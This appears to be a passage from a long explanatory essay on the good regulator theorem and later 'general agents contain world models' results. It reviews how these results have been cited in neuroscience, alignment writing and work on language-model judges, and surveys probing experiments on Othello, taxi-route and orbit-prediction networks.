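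The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the lever worked only once in a hundred pulls, the limit on the error at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 would be about 0.015, which is larger than the probability of 0.01. An agent could therefore meet the standard of competence and still treat the event as impossible.

This result differs from Virgo and colleagues' theorem because the extracted probabilities must be approximately true. It also differs from older representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's theorem in decision theory, which show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it had certain beliefs and desires. *General agents contain world models* points out that one might fit such beliefs even to an agent that acts purely at random, and that they need not match the environment.

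### One-step goals

The same paper includes a negative result about myopic agents, which have only goals that they must achieve immediately after their first action. Such an agent can be optimal even if nobody can infer any bounds on a given transition probability from its behaviour.

To be optimal, a myopic agent needs to know only which action is best for each target. If every action in the environment has the same effects, any choice is optimal, whatever the probability of a particular result. Observing optimal choices therefore can't rule out any value of that probability from 0 to 1. If an agent picks lever A over lever B to open a gate, we learn that A is at least as likely to work, but a ranking of actions is not enough to simulate the environment.

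A language model that produces one token at a time isn't necessarily myopic in this sense. Myopia depends on how far ahead an agent's goals reach, and an agent may write one token at a time during a task that takes hours. A base model isn't a myopic agent either, because it gives probabilities for the next token instead of choosing actions to reach a goal. Those probabilities are already a model of how text continues, but the theorem does not address whether they involve a model of the world that the text describes.

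### An agent that breaks the assumption

The competence assumption is strict, because if the agent fails completely at even one goal, δ equals 1 and the error bound guarantees nothing. To see what happens in that case, Richens and colleagues ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount of training, and queried them about goals of depth 10 to 600. At every depth and amount of training, the agents failed completely at some goals.

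The extraction still worked on average. At depth 10, the mean error in the estimated probabilities was 0.171 for the least trained agents and 0.066 for the most trained. With deeper goals, the error fell to 0.031 for the most trained agents but only to 0.155 for the least trained. In both cases it stopped falling at about depth 200, because deeper goals could not extract knowledge that the agents lacked.

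The experiment supports the theorem's broader message less than it may seem. According to the paper's appendix, the agents were model-based, meaning that they estimated the transition probabilities from experience and used those estimates to choose actions. The extraction procedure had no access to the estimates, so recovering them from behaviour did test the procedure. But the experimenters had built the world model into the agents. Testing whether competence produces a model would have required running the procedure on agents that weren't built with one.

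### Containing a model and using one

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) presented the result in *General agents need world models* at a machine-learning conference in July 2025. A poster with the same title, by Richens, Abel and colleagues, summarized it as "Agents = World models" and "No model-free path to AGI". By October 2025 the paper's title had changed to *General agents contain world models*.

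The new title fits the proof better. "Need" in the old title suggests that agents rely on a world model when they act, whereas the theorem shows that an experimenter can calculate one from their choices. *General agents contain world models* states explicitly that the theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A policy here is the rule that gives an action for every history and goal.

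Suppose a table lists the best button for every version of the lever goal. An experimenter could find the switching point in the table and infer that the gate opens about 30% of the time. The table contains that information, but nothing in it calculates the probability or uses it to choose a button. In terms of the four senses of "model" set out earlier, the theorem shows that an agent contains information about how the world changes, but not that it makes predictions or uses them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that one can view even action policies as implicitly containing a model of the world, which is a similarly weak sense of "contain".

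Defenders of the claim can again argue from compression, since no physical agent could store such a table for every goal and every history. They still have to rule out other compact solutions, but the theorem improves their argument by specifying what information the compact network must encode in some form.

The extraction can also miss a model that exists. An agent might know exactly how the gate works but plan badly and press the wrong button. Examining its internal workings could then reveal knowledge that isn't evident from its choices.

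A predecessor to this theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), shows that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Adapting to such changes requires more knowledge than handling new goals in a fixed environment. If two variables always change together within a single time step, the transition probabilities may be the same whichever one causes the other, so an agent can plan well without knowing the direction. But if someone later interferes with one of the variables, the agent will need to know whether the other will change too.

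### Random choices and hidden states

The general-agents theorem does not cover agents that choose partly at random or see only part of their environment, as language-model agents commonly do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For random agents, the experimenter looks at how often the agent presses each button and finds where green becomes more common than red. This works only if δ is below ½. An agent that chooses between the buttons by tossing a fair coin, and then acts optimally, gets at least half of the best available chance of success, yet the experimenter can learn nothing about the gate from its choices. The error bound is also larger than for agents that do not randomise. For a probability of 0.3, a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.11 instead of 0.07. Cifuentes suggests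 that randomness lets an agent avoid learning exactly which strategy is best.

He also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. The agent chooses between having the gate open on one pull and having it stay closed on several pulls in a row, and no longer has to count successes. If the true probability of opening is 0.3, the gate has a 0.343 chance of staying closed three times, so an optimal agent prefers this to a single opening. It has a 0.240 chance of staying closed four times, so the agent then prefers the opening. These two choices place the probability of opening between about 0.276 and 0.318. As the goals get deeper, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original bound.

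The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no deadline. After pressing a button, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the lever and pull it as many times as the goal requires, and no strategy has a better chance of success. Only the choice of button requires knowledge. To choose well, the agent must know how likely the gate is to open, even if it can never see the gate.

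Cifuentes calls the result counterintuitive and says it would fail if goals referred only to what the agent can observe. An agent to which everything looked the same could then be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, because random wandering would no longer be optimal.

Both points matter for language models. Goals about hidden states are common, since a user who asks an agent to fix a server fault, for example, cares about the server's real state. But training can reward only what someone or something can check. If the agent never receives feedback about a hidden state, it is hard to see how training would make it competent at goals that depend on that state. Deadlines are also normal in practical work.

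### How much competence the theorem assumes

Cifuentes's explanation also supports the objection that the original theorem's premise is too close to its conclusion. Choosing between "at most three openings" and "more than three" amounts to answering a question about the probability that the gate opens. An agent that chooses well for every k, every action and every result has in effect answered a complete set of questions about the transition probabilities, so it is less surprising that an experimenter can recover those probabilities.

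The theorem still has content. Its premise concerns how often the agent succeeds, which one can measure without knowing anything about the agent's beliefs, and deriving an error bound from success rates takes a nontrivial proof. *General agents contain world models* notes that the proof uses only a small subset of the goals, and suggests that other sets of tasks would probably also work. Cifuentes's simpler goals support this. But for each transition, at least one goal must depend on that transition's probability. An agent that repairs nine software faults out of ten may never have faced a goal that depends on how often a particular command fails, so the theorem gives no reason to think that its behaviour encodes that frequency.

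The theorem could replace step 1 of the original argument with a sound premise if step 2 also changed. The new step 2 would be that the language model meets the competence condition in a particular environment. One could test this in a small simulated world whose states the model can see in full, by describing goals in words, measuring how often the model succeeds, and calculating transition probabilities from its first moves. If the model met the condition, its behaviour would provably encode how that world changes. Extending the conclusion to the world at large would require competence at a vast range of goals in an environment whose states nobody can list or fully observe. Language models' brittle performance on reworded tasks is already evidence against such competence.

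The table compares what each theorem assumes and what would follow for a language model that met its assumptions.

| Result | Main assumptions | What counts as a model | What would follow for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Exact sight of the state, lowest possible outcome entropy, no unnecessary randomness | A mapping from states to actions | Its outputs are a function of the situation, possibly a constant one |
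| Wentworth | Optimal choices, varied tasks, a minimal memory formed before the task is known | A record equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states | Its memory preserves what its observations revealed about the state |
| Virgo and colleagues | A deterministic system in which regulation never fails, and an observer who chooses the interpretation | Beliefs that an observer can attribute consistently | An observer can describe it as having beliefs, perhaps trivial ones |
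| *The Algorithmic Regulator* | Simpler outcomes with the regulator than without it, and a prior that favours short programs | Information that regulator and world share | It probably shares information with the system it regulates |
| *General agents contain world models* | A finite, fully visible environment, choices without randomness, limited failure at all goals up to depth n | Transition probabilities that an experimenter can extract from choices | Its behaviour encodes how the environment changes, within a known error |
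| Cifuentes, random choices and hidden states | δ below ½, and goals about the real states with no deadline | The same | The same, with a larger error bound |

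## How the theorem has been cited, from brain science to language models

The 1970 paper states its result in weaker and stronger forms. The proof covers only the simplest optimal regulators and establishes a mapping. The abstract is also limited to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple", but it calls the mapping an isomorphism and adds, "Making a model is thus necessary." The title omits the restriction. The popular reading therefore appears on the paper's first page, and someone who repeats it isn't misquoting Conant and Ashby.

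Later writers often change the verb too. The title says that a regulator must be a model, but they often write that it must contain one or have access to one. In the proof, the "model" is just the regulator's pattern of actions. "Contain" suggests a separate part that someone might find inside a brain or a network, which the proof doesn't address. "Have access to" is looser still, since a regulator could meet it by consulting a manual.

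### Brains and robots

Imran Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* collects examples from psychology, neuroscience and robotics. One is a 2013 perspective paper by the psychologist Martin Seligman and three co-authors. By Thobani's account, they cite the theorem as proof that a brain needs internal models to regulate its dealings with the environment well. They are interested in prospection, which means forming expectations about the future and simulating possible futures, so their "model" has to make predictions that a person can use. The theorem doesn't show even that a regulator's response depends on the state of its environment, because a regulator that always responds the same way can satisfy it.

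The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi cited the theorem in 2021 as showing that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. According to Thobani, Piantadosi explains "model" as an isomorphism in which the model's dynamics mirror the target's. This is closer to Conant and Ashby's abstract, but their proof doesn't involve dynamics. For example, the pedestrian who waits on green and amber and walks on red satisfies the theorem without reproducing the order of the lights.

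In robotics, Christopher Atkeson wrote a paper of advice for new graduate students in 2020. According to Thobani, it cites both the theorem and the internal model principle as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. The 1970 proof compares only finished regulators, so it can't show what a robot acquires while learning.

Thobani's footnotes list several more works that cite one or both results, including some by the neuroscientists Lisa Feldman Barrett, Anil Seth and Michael Graziano. He doesn't quote these works, so the list shows how widely the results are cited but not how much each argument depends on them. Virgo and colleagues also see the theorem's influence in some work on the free-energy principle and in a 2018 definition of "semantic information" by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert.

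Some arguments cite the theorem without needing it. A commenter on *fixing the good regulator theorem* describes how Chris Frith and Thomas Metzinger used it in an argument about self-punishment. In their argument, a person who tries to avoid punishment by society is trying to regulate society's behaviour. To succeed, the person must internalise a model of what society wants, and this model then begins to regulate the person. The commenter found some form of this plausible but thought that the theorem's mathematics had little to do with it. That seems right. People need to know what others will punish because different groups punish different conduct, and we don't need a theorem about entropy to show this.

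### Alignment researchers

People who work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have applied the theorem to machines that don't exist yet. In one informal version, every decent regulator must include a model, so a superintelligent robot guarding a greenhouse must be able to model the many ways an intruder might try to fool it.

Replacing "optimal" with "decent" takes the claim outside the theorem, which covers only optimal regulators. The conclusion about the robot is still reasonable, but it depends on the assumption that intruders use many tricks and that each trick requires a different response. In that case, a successful guard must tell the tricks apart, as a winning player must tell the numbers apart in the number game. An ordinary burglar alarm that sounds whenever a circuit breaks also follows a mapping, but from the state of the circuit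 rather than the intruder's location.

Some of the theorem's sharpest critics came from the same community. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He considered the claim false if making a model has its usual meaning, such as reconstructing a system's variables and structure.

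His repaired theorem then led to new claims about neural networks. One commenter concluded that networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks "will build, remember, and use internal models of their environments", and was amazed that this could be proved, at least under plausible conditions. But the commenter also noted that training data may not be varied enough for every difference in the world to require a different action, and so settled on a weaker claim, that a network will increasingly store whatever information has mattered to its performance so far in training. The repaired theorem supports something close to this weaker claim, though it assumes an optimum that real training may not reach.

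Another commenter drafted a summary for other readers, saying that when a network learns from real-world data, its weights can be regarded as a model of the world. The commenter first wrote that every aspect of the system had to be relevant to the task, then revised this condition after someone objected that an aspect can be relevant without ever changing the best action. Such corrections are rare in the theorem's history, perhaps because few people who cite it discuss the proof with someone who has worked through it.

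### The theorem applied to language models

Texts that name the theorem and apply it to language models are hard to find. The most prominent is *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025). A revised version appeared in May 2026 in an issue of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* on world models.

They attribute to Conant and Ashby the claim that a good regulator "must contain a good approximation" of the system, and they describe the relation between regulator and system as one-to-one. Neither claim is in the proof, where the mapping can send many states to one action and an action need not approximate anything.

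For AI systems, Alicea and colleagues identify R with the model of the world and S with the training dataset. This creates two difficulties. First, they name no outcome that a language model and its training data jointly determine. The obvious candidate is the training penalty, but a network that gives every word the same probability regulates that penalty perfectly by the entropy standard. Second, a one-to-one mapping between the states of the model and the items in the dataset would amount to memorising the dataset. But they want a compressed representation, and they write that a model cannot simply be a copy of the system.

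Alicea and colleagues' remarks on language models are mostly analogies. They imagine a system that sends its regulator bursts of information at irregular intervals, like avalanches on a sandpile, and compare this with how a language model generates each token from the preceding text. They also mention the "aha! moments" of a DeepSeek reasoning model, in which it seems to suddenly recognise a solution after a long sequence of text. They caution that people assume these are moments of recognition without evidence of an internal model behind them. They misstate the theorem but don't use it to prove that language models have world models, and the "may" in their title is accurate.

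JOPRO's announcement of the published version, *Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A* (2026), says that any "sufficiently effective" regulator must "in some meaningful sense" embody a model. Jesse Parent, one of the co-authors, founded and directs JOPRO. The phrase "in some meaningful sense" is a sensible hedge, but "sufficiently effective" extends the claim beyond optimal regulators to include one that takes the right action 99% of the time and randomly takes the wrong one otherwise.

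A much bolder statement appears in *Sequence 4* (2026), a set of unsigned study notes on a series of blog posts about cybernetics. According to the notes, the theorem "guarantees that effective AI must have models", and this makes it possible to align AI systems by restricting which models their architecture allows. The notes also credit large language models with rich internal models, but on different grounds, namely that no finite set of rules could capture their flexible behaviour. (A language model is a finite set of numbers with fixed rules for combining them, so this can't be literally true.)

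The argument in *Sequence 4* fails because it uses "model" in two senses. The notes accept that a thermostat has a model and that even a lookup table counts as one. The guarantee is easy to believe on that definition. But the alignment proposal requires models whose contents engineers can inspect, for example to check whether they distinguish harm from help. An AI system could satisfy the guarantee with something like a lookup table, which would have no such contents to inspect.

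### Language models as judges

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, apply the theorem more carefully and test their framework with experiments. They study language models used as judges, which read another model's output and report what is wrong with it. They argue that the judge is acting as a regulator if the other model revises its work in response.

Their experiments vary the information given to the judge. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. In three separate runs, a judge given only this answer found nothing wrong. When the same judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

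The pattern held on a larger scale, in a collection of claims to be checked against documents. Without the documents, three judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With the documents, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795, although the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Acting on an uninformed judge's reports could also do harm. In a test of following instructions, the share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70% after one round of such feedback. Telling the model to revise its answer without a report raised the share to 87%.

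Kumar and colleagues first summarise the theorem as saying that an optimal regulator "must contain a model of the system it regulates". That isn't true of every optimal regulator, since the Coin-tosser in the three-state example is optimal and follows no mapping. They correct this a little later, explaining that the theorem is narrower than its title, that it concerns the simplest optimal regulator and a many-to-one mapping, and that this regulator minimises the entropy of the outcome rather than its badness.

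They then define an adequate judge as one whose internal map never merges two situations that deserve different verdicts. This is a good requirement, but it doesn't come from the 1970 proof. A judge that gives the same verdict in two cases that need different ones will be wrong in at least one of them, whatever its entropy. The assignment of S, R and Z is also imperfect, because the judge's report doesn't determine the outcome. Another language model reads the report and revises the answer, possibly badly.

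Before running their experiments, they wrote down 83 testable clauses. They tested 81, of which 32 met the standard set in advance and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions they derived from the theory failed, and they say their advice to designers is based on the measurements rather than the framing. The results are useful evidence about what judges need to see, but don't confirm the theorem.

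### From mistakes to "no model"

Someone could also use the popular reading to argue against language models. Suppose a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer cites it. The argument would be that the chatbot regulated badly, that good regulators have models, and that the chatbot therefore has no model and can never be trusted to regulate well.

Even if the popular reading is true, it is a fallacy to infer from bad regulation that the regulator has no model. Every good pianist has practised, but so have plenty of bad ones. In the theorem's weak sense of "model", a player who always answers α in the number game follows a mapping and still loses two rounds out of three. In the stronger sense, a pilot with an accurate map of the river in his head can run aground because he turned the wheel too late. The next step, from no model to no good regulation, does follow from the popular reading, but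 that reading is faulty, since the golf putter succeeds every time without a model in any useful sense.

The closest that published work comes to this argument is an entry in one of Kumar and colleagues' tables. The table lists Ashby's requirements for a regulator and marks the required model as "absent" in the typical language-model judge. This doesn't fit their own analysis, which says that a judge without the source material does implement a map, but one that merges cases it should separate. The map is inadequate because of the judge's input. The same network did far better once it was given the documents, so its earlier mistakes don't show that it was incapable of modelling the situation.

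Alicea and colleagues attribute several failures of AI systems, including hallucination (the invention of false statements), to runaway regulation, but they don't infer that the systems have no model. *Sequence 4* comes close to the second half of the argument, claiming that pure pattern matching lacks explicit models and that black-box systems can't reliably preserve the distinctions that people care about. But the same notes also say that language models have rich internal models, so they don't complete the argument either.

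Mistakes can still be evidence about what a network has learned. For example, a pattern in the errors of the skin-lesion classifier that treated rulers as a sign of malignancy would point to that shortcut. This inference depends on which mistakes a system makes and in what circumstances. The argument from the theorem uses only the fact that a system makes some mistakes, which shows very little about what it has learned.

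### An ancestor of newer theorems

Since 2025, writers have more often mentioned the theorem as a forerunner of results about AI agents. Nayebi (2026) does this well in one sentence of *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, a post on Carnegie Mellon University's machine-learning blog. He credits Conant and Ashby with the idea that successful control requires a model, but warns that their notion of a model can be trivial, because an agent can succeed at simple tasks by always taking the same action.

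Nayebi then relies on his own theorem about an agent's average performance over a set of diagnostic tasks. The general-agents theorem needs a guarantee for every goal, whereas Nayebi's agent may fail badly at some tasks if its average shortfall is small. The tasks work like bets. Suppose two different histories lead to situations that look the same now, but a certain outcome has a 90% chance of occurring after the first history and a 10% chance after the second. The agent bets on whether the outcome will occur and wins 1 if it is right.

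An agent that remembers which of the two histories it had can win 0.9 on average. If its memory has merged them, and they are equally common, it wins only 0.5, because any bet that suits one history is wrong for the other. Merging them therefore reduces the average win by 0.4, so an agent whose average loss on this bet is at most 0.05 can have merged them in no more than an eighth of cases. Its memory must usually preserve the difference.

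This covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, and concerns what they can observe as a result of their actions. Nayebi points out that different hidden mechanisms may have the same observable effects, so a competent agent might never identify the true one. He also agrees with Richens and colleagues that an agent can succeed at one-step goals without a world model, and gives the thermostat as an example.

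Nayebi is less careful when he sums up, writing that an agent's internal organisation must "mirror" the external structure of its tasks. The betting argument shows only that certain histories must leave the agent's memory in different states. An agent that stored a complete recording of its past would meet this requirement, and a recording needn't mirror the structure of the tasks. He also shows that if two agents have minimal solutions to the same tasks, the internal states of one can be translated into those of the other. But he notes that the translation may be arbitrarily complex, and training doesn't guarantee minimal solutions.

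An unsigned explainer, *Every Good Regulator Must Be a Model*, contains both good and bad readings of the theorem. It begins by saying that if you regulate well without unused machinery, you have built a model, and that for a brain keeping its owner alive, the alternative "isn't structurally available". Later it accurately lists what the theorem doesn't say, starting with the point that not every optimal regulator is a model. Near the end, it describes the general-agents theorem as "essentially the same theorem restated".

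The same slogan is used for both theorems, but their premises and conclusions differ. Richens and colleagues didn't present their result as a restatement of Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem. According to Kumar and colleagues, Richens's group rejects Conant and Ashby's interpretation of that theorem and holds that it shows only that an agent which minimises entropy has a deterministic policy.

A paper can also cite a newer theorem to support the old wording. Zhuravlev (2026), in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers*, applies the idea to a speculative theory of physics in which space and time emerge from a network that keeps rewriting itself. An "observer" is a part of this network that persists. Zhuravlev labels the observer's internal state R, the rest of the network S, and the observer's prediction error Z, then uses Virgo and colleagues' theorem to conclude that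 such observers have internal models.

Zhuravlev's choice of Z repeats a mistake that is easy to make with language models. It treats making the average error small as the same as making the error predictable, but a predictor that is always wrong by the same amount has a perfectly predictable error. The paper's use of "model" is a larger problem. Virgo and colleagues prove that an outside observer can interpret a regulator as having beliefs, possibly trivial ones. Zhuravlev reports this correctly, but the next part of the paper opens with "Having established that observers must model their environment", which turns a result about how a system can be described into a requirement on what it contains. The paper's definition of prediction error also assumes from the start that every observer has an internal model.

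### The same conclusion without the theorem

Some of the most confident claims about AI and world models neither mention Conant and Ashby nor depend on their 1970 paper. In a conference poster, Richens and colleagues use the general-agents theorem to advise that researchers "should focus on learning good world models". They also state that an agent's capability can't exceed its ability to understand and simulate the world. That goes further than the theorem, which shows that someone else could extract a simulation from the agent's choices. The poster does include the exception for agents with one-step goals.

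Suwandi (2025), in *No World Model, No General AI*, presents the same theorem to a wider audience as a proof of what Ilya Sutskever had said about language models in 2023. Suwandi writes that Google DeepMind's researchers showed Sutskever's claim to be "a fundamental law governing all general agents". He describes the theorem's set-up accurately, including the limit on the agent's failure rate and the finite depth of its goals. He contrasts the theorem with the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that "the world is its own best model" and that intelligent behaviour could arise from perceiving and acting without internal representations.

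The theorem doesn't match the claim it supposedly proves. Sutskever was talking about networks that predict text, whereas the theorem is about agents that choose actions to reach goals. The error resembles the one in step 2 of the original argument, where someone calls a language model a regulator without saying what it regulates.

Suwandi is more tentative about the consequences. He writes that if the results hold, the race to build ever larger language models "might be secretly a race" towards more sophisticated world models. This is a reasonable conjecture about what training produces, and researchers can test it with experiments on trained networks.

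### How much influence the theorem has had

The theorem is famous. A commenter on Wentworth's post counted 1,317 citations, and *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* later gave a figure above 1,700. The commenter also found an unanswered question on a mathematics forum that compared the theorem's importance in control theory to that of Einstein's work in physics. Researchers who doubt its usefulness also acknowledge its reputation. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li and colleagues call the spirit of the original paper "inspirational for many", and *The Algorithmic Regulator* describes the theorem as influential while reporting criticism of its loose definitions of "model" and "goodness".

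A citation count doesn't show what the citing authors took from the paper. The commenter suspected an information cascade, in which people read the confident title, saw how many others had cited it and assumed somebody had checked the proof. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it. People could also have read the whole paper and reached the popular interpretation, because Conant and Ashby conclude that the brain must model its environment.

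The theorem's influence is even harder to establish because the psychologist Kenneth Craik had already proposed in the 1940s that people think with internal models of the world. A researcher who held this belief might cite Conant and Ashby for support without having been persuaded by them. Seligman and his co-authors used the theorem as a proof, so it had a definite role in their argument, but the examples from psychology and robotics don't show that it changed anyone's mind.

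The theorem has had little documented influence on thinking about language models. Alicea and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues built their frameworks on it, but neither group uses it to prove that language models have world models. The clearest case of someone using this line of work to draw a conclusion about neural networks is the enthusiastic commenter on Wentworth's post, who relied on the repaired version. Nayebi names Richens and colleagues' work as an important inspiration and mentions Conant and Ashby as history. Sutskever's argument has a different basis. The theorem may have more influence in talks, podcasts and private conversations, which leave fewer written traces, but the written record gives no reason to think that people believe language models have world models because of it.

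## Experiments on competence with and without a world model

The popular reading of the theorem predicts that every network that does a task very well has a model of what the task is about. Testing this requires a definition of "model" that a competent network could fail to meet. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* offers one based on a network's internal workings rather than its score.

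### A definition that a network can fail

The robot vacuum cleaner from the opening section shows how the definition works. Let w be the state of the living room, α the camera that turns it into an image, f₁ the first part of the network's computation, and φ(w) the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. The network contains a world model if some function g can read that position off the network's internal activity:

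g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Without further restrictions, every network would pass, because one could choose any g and call its output "the model". So g and φ must both be simple. Usually g is linear, meaning it only takes weighted sums of the network's internal numbers, and φ is something a person can understand.

Two more conditions exclude trivial models. The model must be learned, meaning that no equally simple function could compute it from the input. If a ceiling camera already produced a floor plan, we would learn nothing about the network by finding a floor plan inside it. This condition also excludes the golf putter, since a constant can be computed from any input. The model must also be emergent, meaning that no equally simple function could compute it from the output. This excludes the robot's position in a network trained to output that position, since the network has to contain it somewhere.

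A model might pass these tests without being used, so the definition also requires that changing the model change some aspect of the output in the way the model implies. Together, the conditions require the model to contain information and to be used, but not to make predictions.

### Probing and intervention

Researchers look for world models with probes. They run a network on many inputs, record its internal activity at one layer, and train a small separate program, the probe, to guess a variable, such as a robot's position, from the recording. If the guesses are accurate on new inputs, the activity carries information about the variable. A powerful probe might do most of the computation itself, so researchers also train one on the activity of an untrained network for comparison.

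Intervention tests whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in its activity. Researchers change the activity until the probe gives a different reading, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output fits the new reading. In an early example, a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked whether the writer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one.

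### A board inside a network

The best-known experiment uses Othello, a game played with black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares and was trained to predict the next square. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board.

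On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on new games was 0.02%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the network is therefore unlikely to be using a lookup table, because the table would have no entries for the missing quarter of the game tree.

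The best probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares on the board, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network misclassified about 26%. Li and colleagues then intervened in 1,000 positions, each time changing one disc in the network's internal representation of the board. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had not affected its predictions. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

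These probes were small neural networks. Linear probes misread more than 20% of squares, which left some doubt about whether g was simple enough. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of that doubt by testing whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. Linear probes then read up to 99.6% of squares correctly, and adding a vector to the network's activity was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors per position.

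The network therefore comes close to meeting the 2025 definition. Captures make the board a complicated function of the list of moves, so the network had to compute the board. Different boards can allow the same legal moves, so the output doesn't determine the board. The interventions show that the network uses the board it computes.

The result also holds for larger networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

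### One board or many local rules

Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the Othello network often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may not always derive the moves from the complete board. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough once few squares are empty. But changing the network's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions, with only 0.112 errors per position, so the network seems to use more than one method.

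The network appears to compute its internal board using many local rules. When a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour. This is right if the move captured B4 and C4, but the rule also fires in some positions where it didn't, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* accepts that the network combines an internal board with "a variety of brittle heuristics".

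The network may compute the board with a bag of tricks, though some people conclude that it has these tricks instead of a world model. A player can update the board after each of up to 60 moves, but this network has only eight layers and must work out all the squares more or less at once. Many local checks, with later ones correcting earlier ones, may be the practical way to do that. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs as local checks on a processor.

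The local rules do make errors in unusual positions more likely. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the network assigns to illegal moves, which is a stricter test than checking only its top prediction. The total stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules. Cao and colleagues did not test by intervention whether the network uses this information, and left that to later work.

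### Taxi routes without a coherent map

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that has no information about the board and always rates the seven columns as equally likely will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of states.

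Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a street map with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers on sequences that gave an origin, a destination and every turn between them, such as "east" or "north". One network was trained on the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, another on routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks through the streets. The networks found valid routes between new pairs of points 96% to 99% of the time. The first network's routes were the shortest possible in 97% of cases.

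To test for a map, Vafa and colleagues used a test they call compression, in which they compared pairs of routes that brought the taxi to the same intersection with the same destination. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both routes, because the streets ahead are the same. In a second test, distinction, they checked whether the network recognised continuations that are possible from one place but not from another.

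| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1.00 on both tests. Some of the low distinction scores may be unfair, because a network that has seen only shortest routes is unlikely to accept a legal but roundabout one. This explanation doesn't apply to the network trained on random walks, which still treated matching routes differently about half the time.

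They also drew the street map that best fitted the random-walk network's journeys. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. True routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes don't explain the map's flaws.

The faults mattered when journeys included detours. When random legal turns replaced 1% of its choices, the network trained on shortest routes completed 69% of journeys validly, down from 99%. Its training routes were about 40 tokens long, so roughly a third of journeys would have included a detour, and nearly all of those must have failed. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% of journeys when half of its turns were replaced.

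The probes could usually read the taxi's location, so these networks had information about it. Vafa and colleagues did not intervene on that information, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the networks meet the 2025 definition. It does show that a network can plan excellent routes without a coherent map of the streets.

Two Othello networks got opposite results on the same tests. The one trained on random games did well, and detours hardly affected it. The one trained on tournament games failed both tests and broke down as soon as it encountered detours. Random games may reveal the rules better than expert games because they include positions that experts avoid. But the tournament network was also trained on only about 110,000 games, compared with 20 million for the other, so the amount of data could explain the difference.

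### Orbits without the force law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network could also move from describing orbits to explaining them. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

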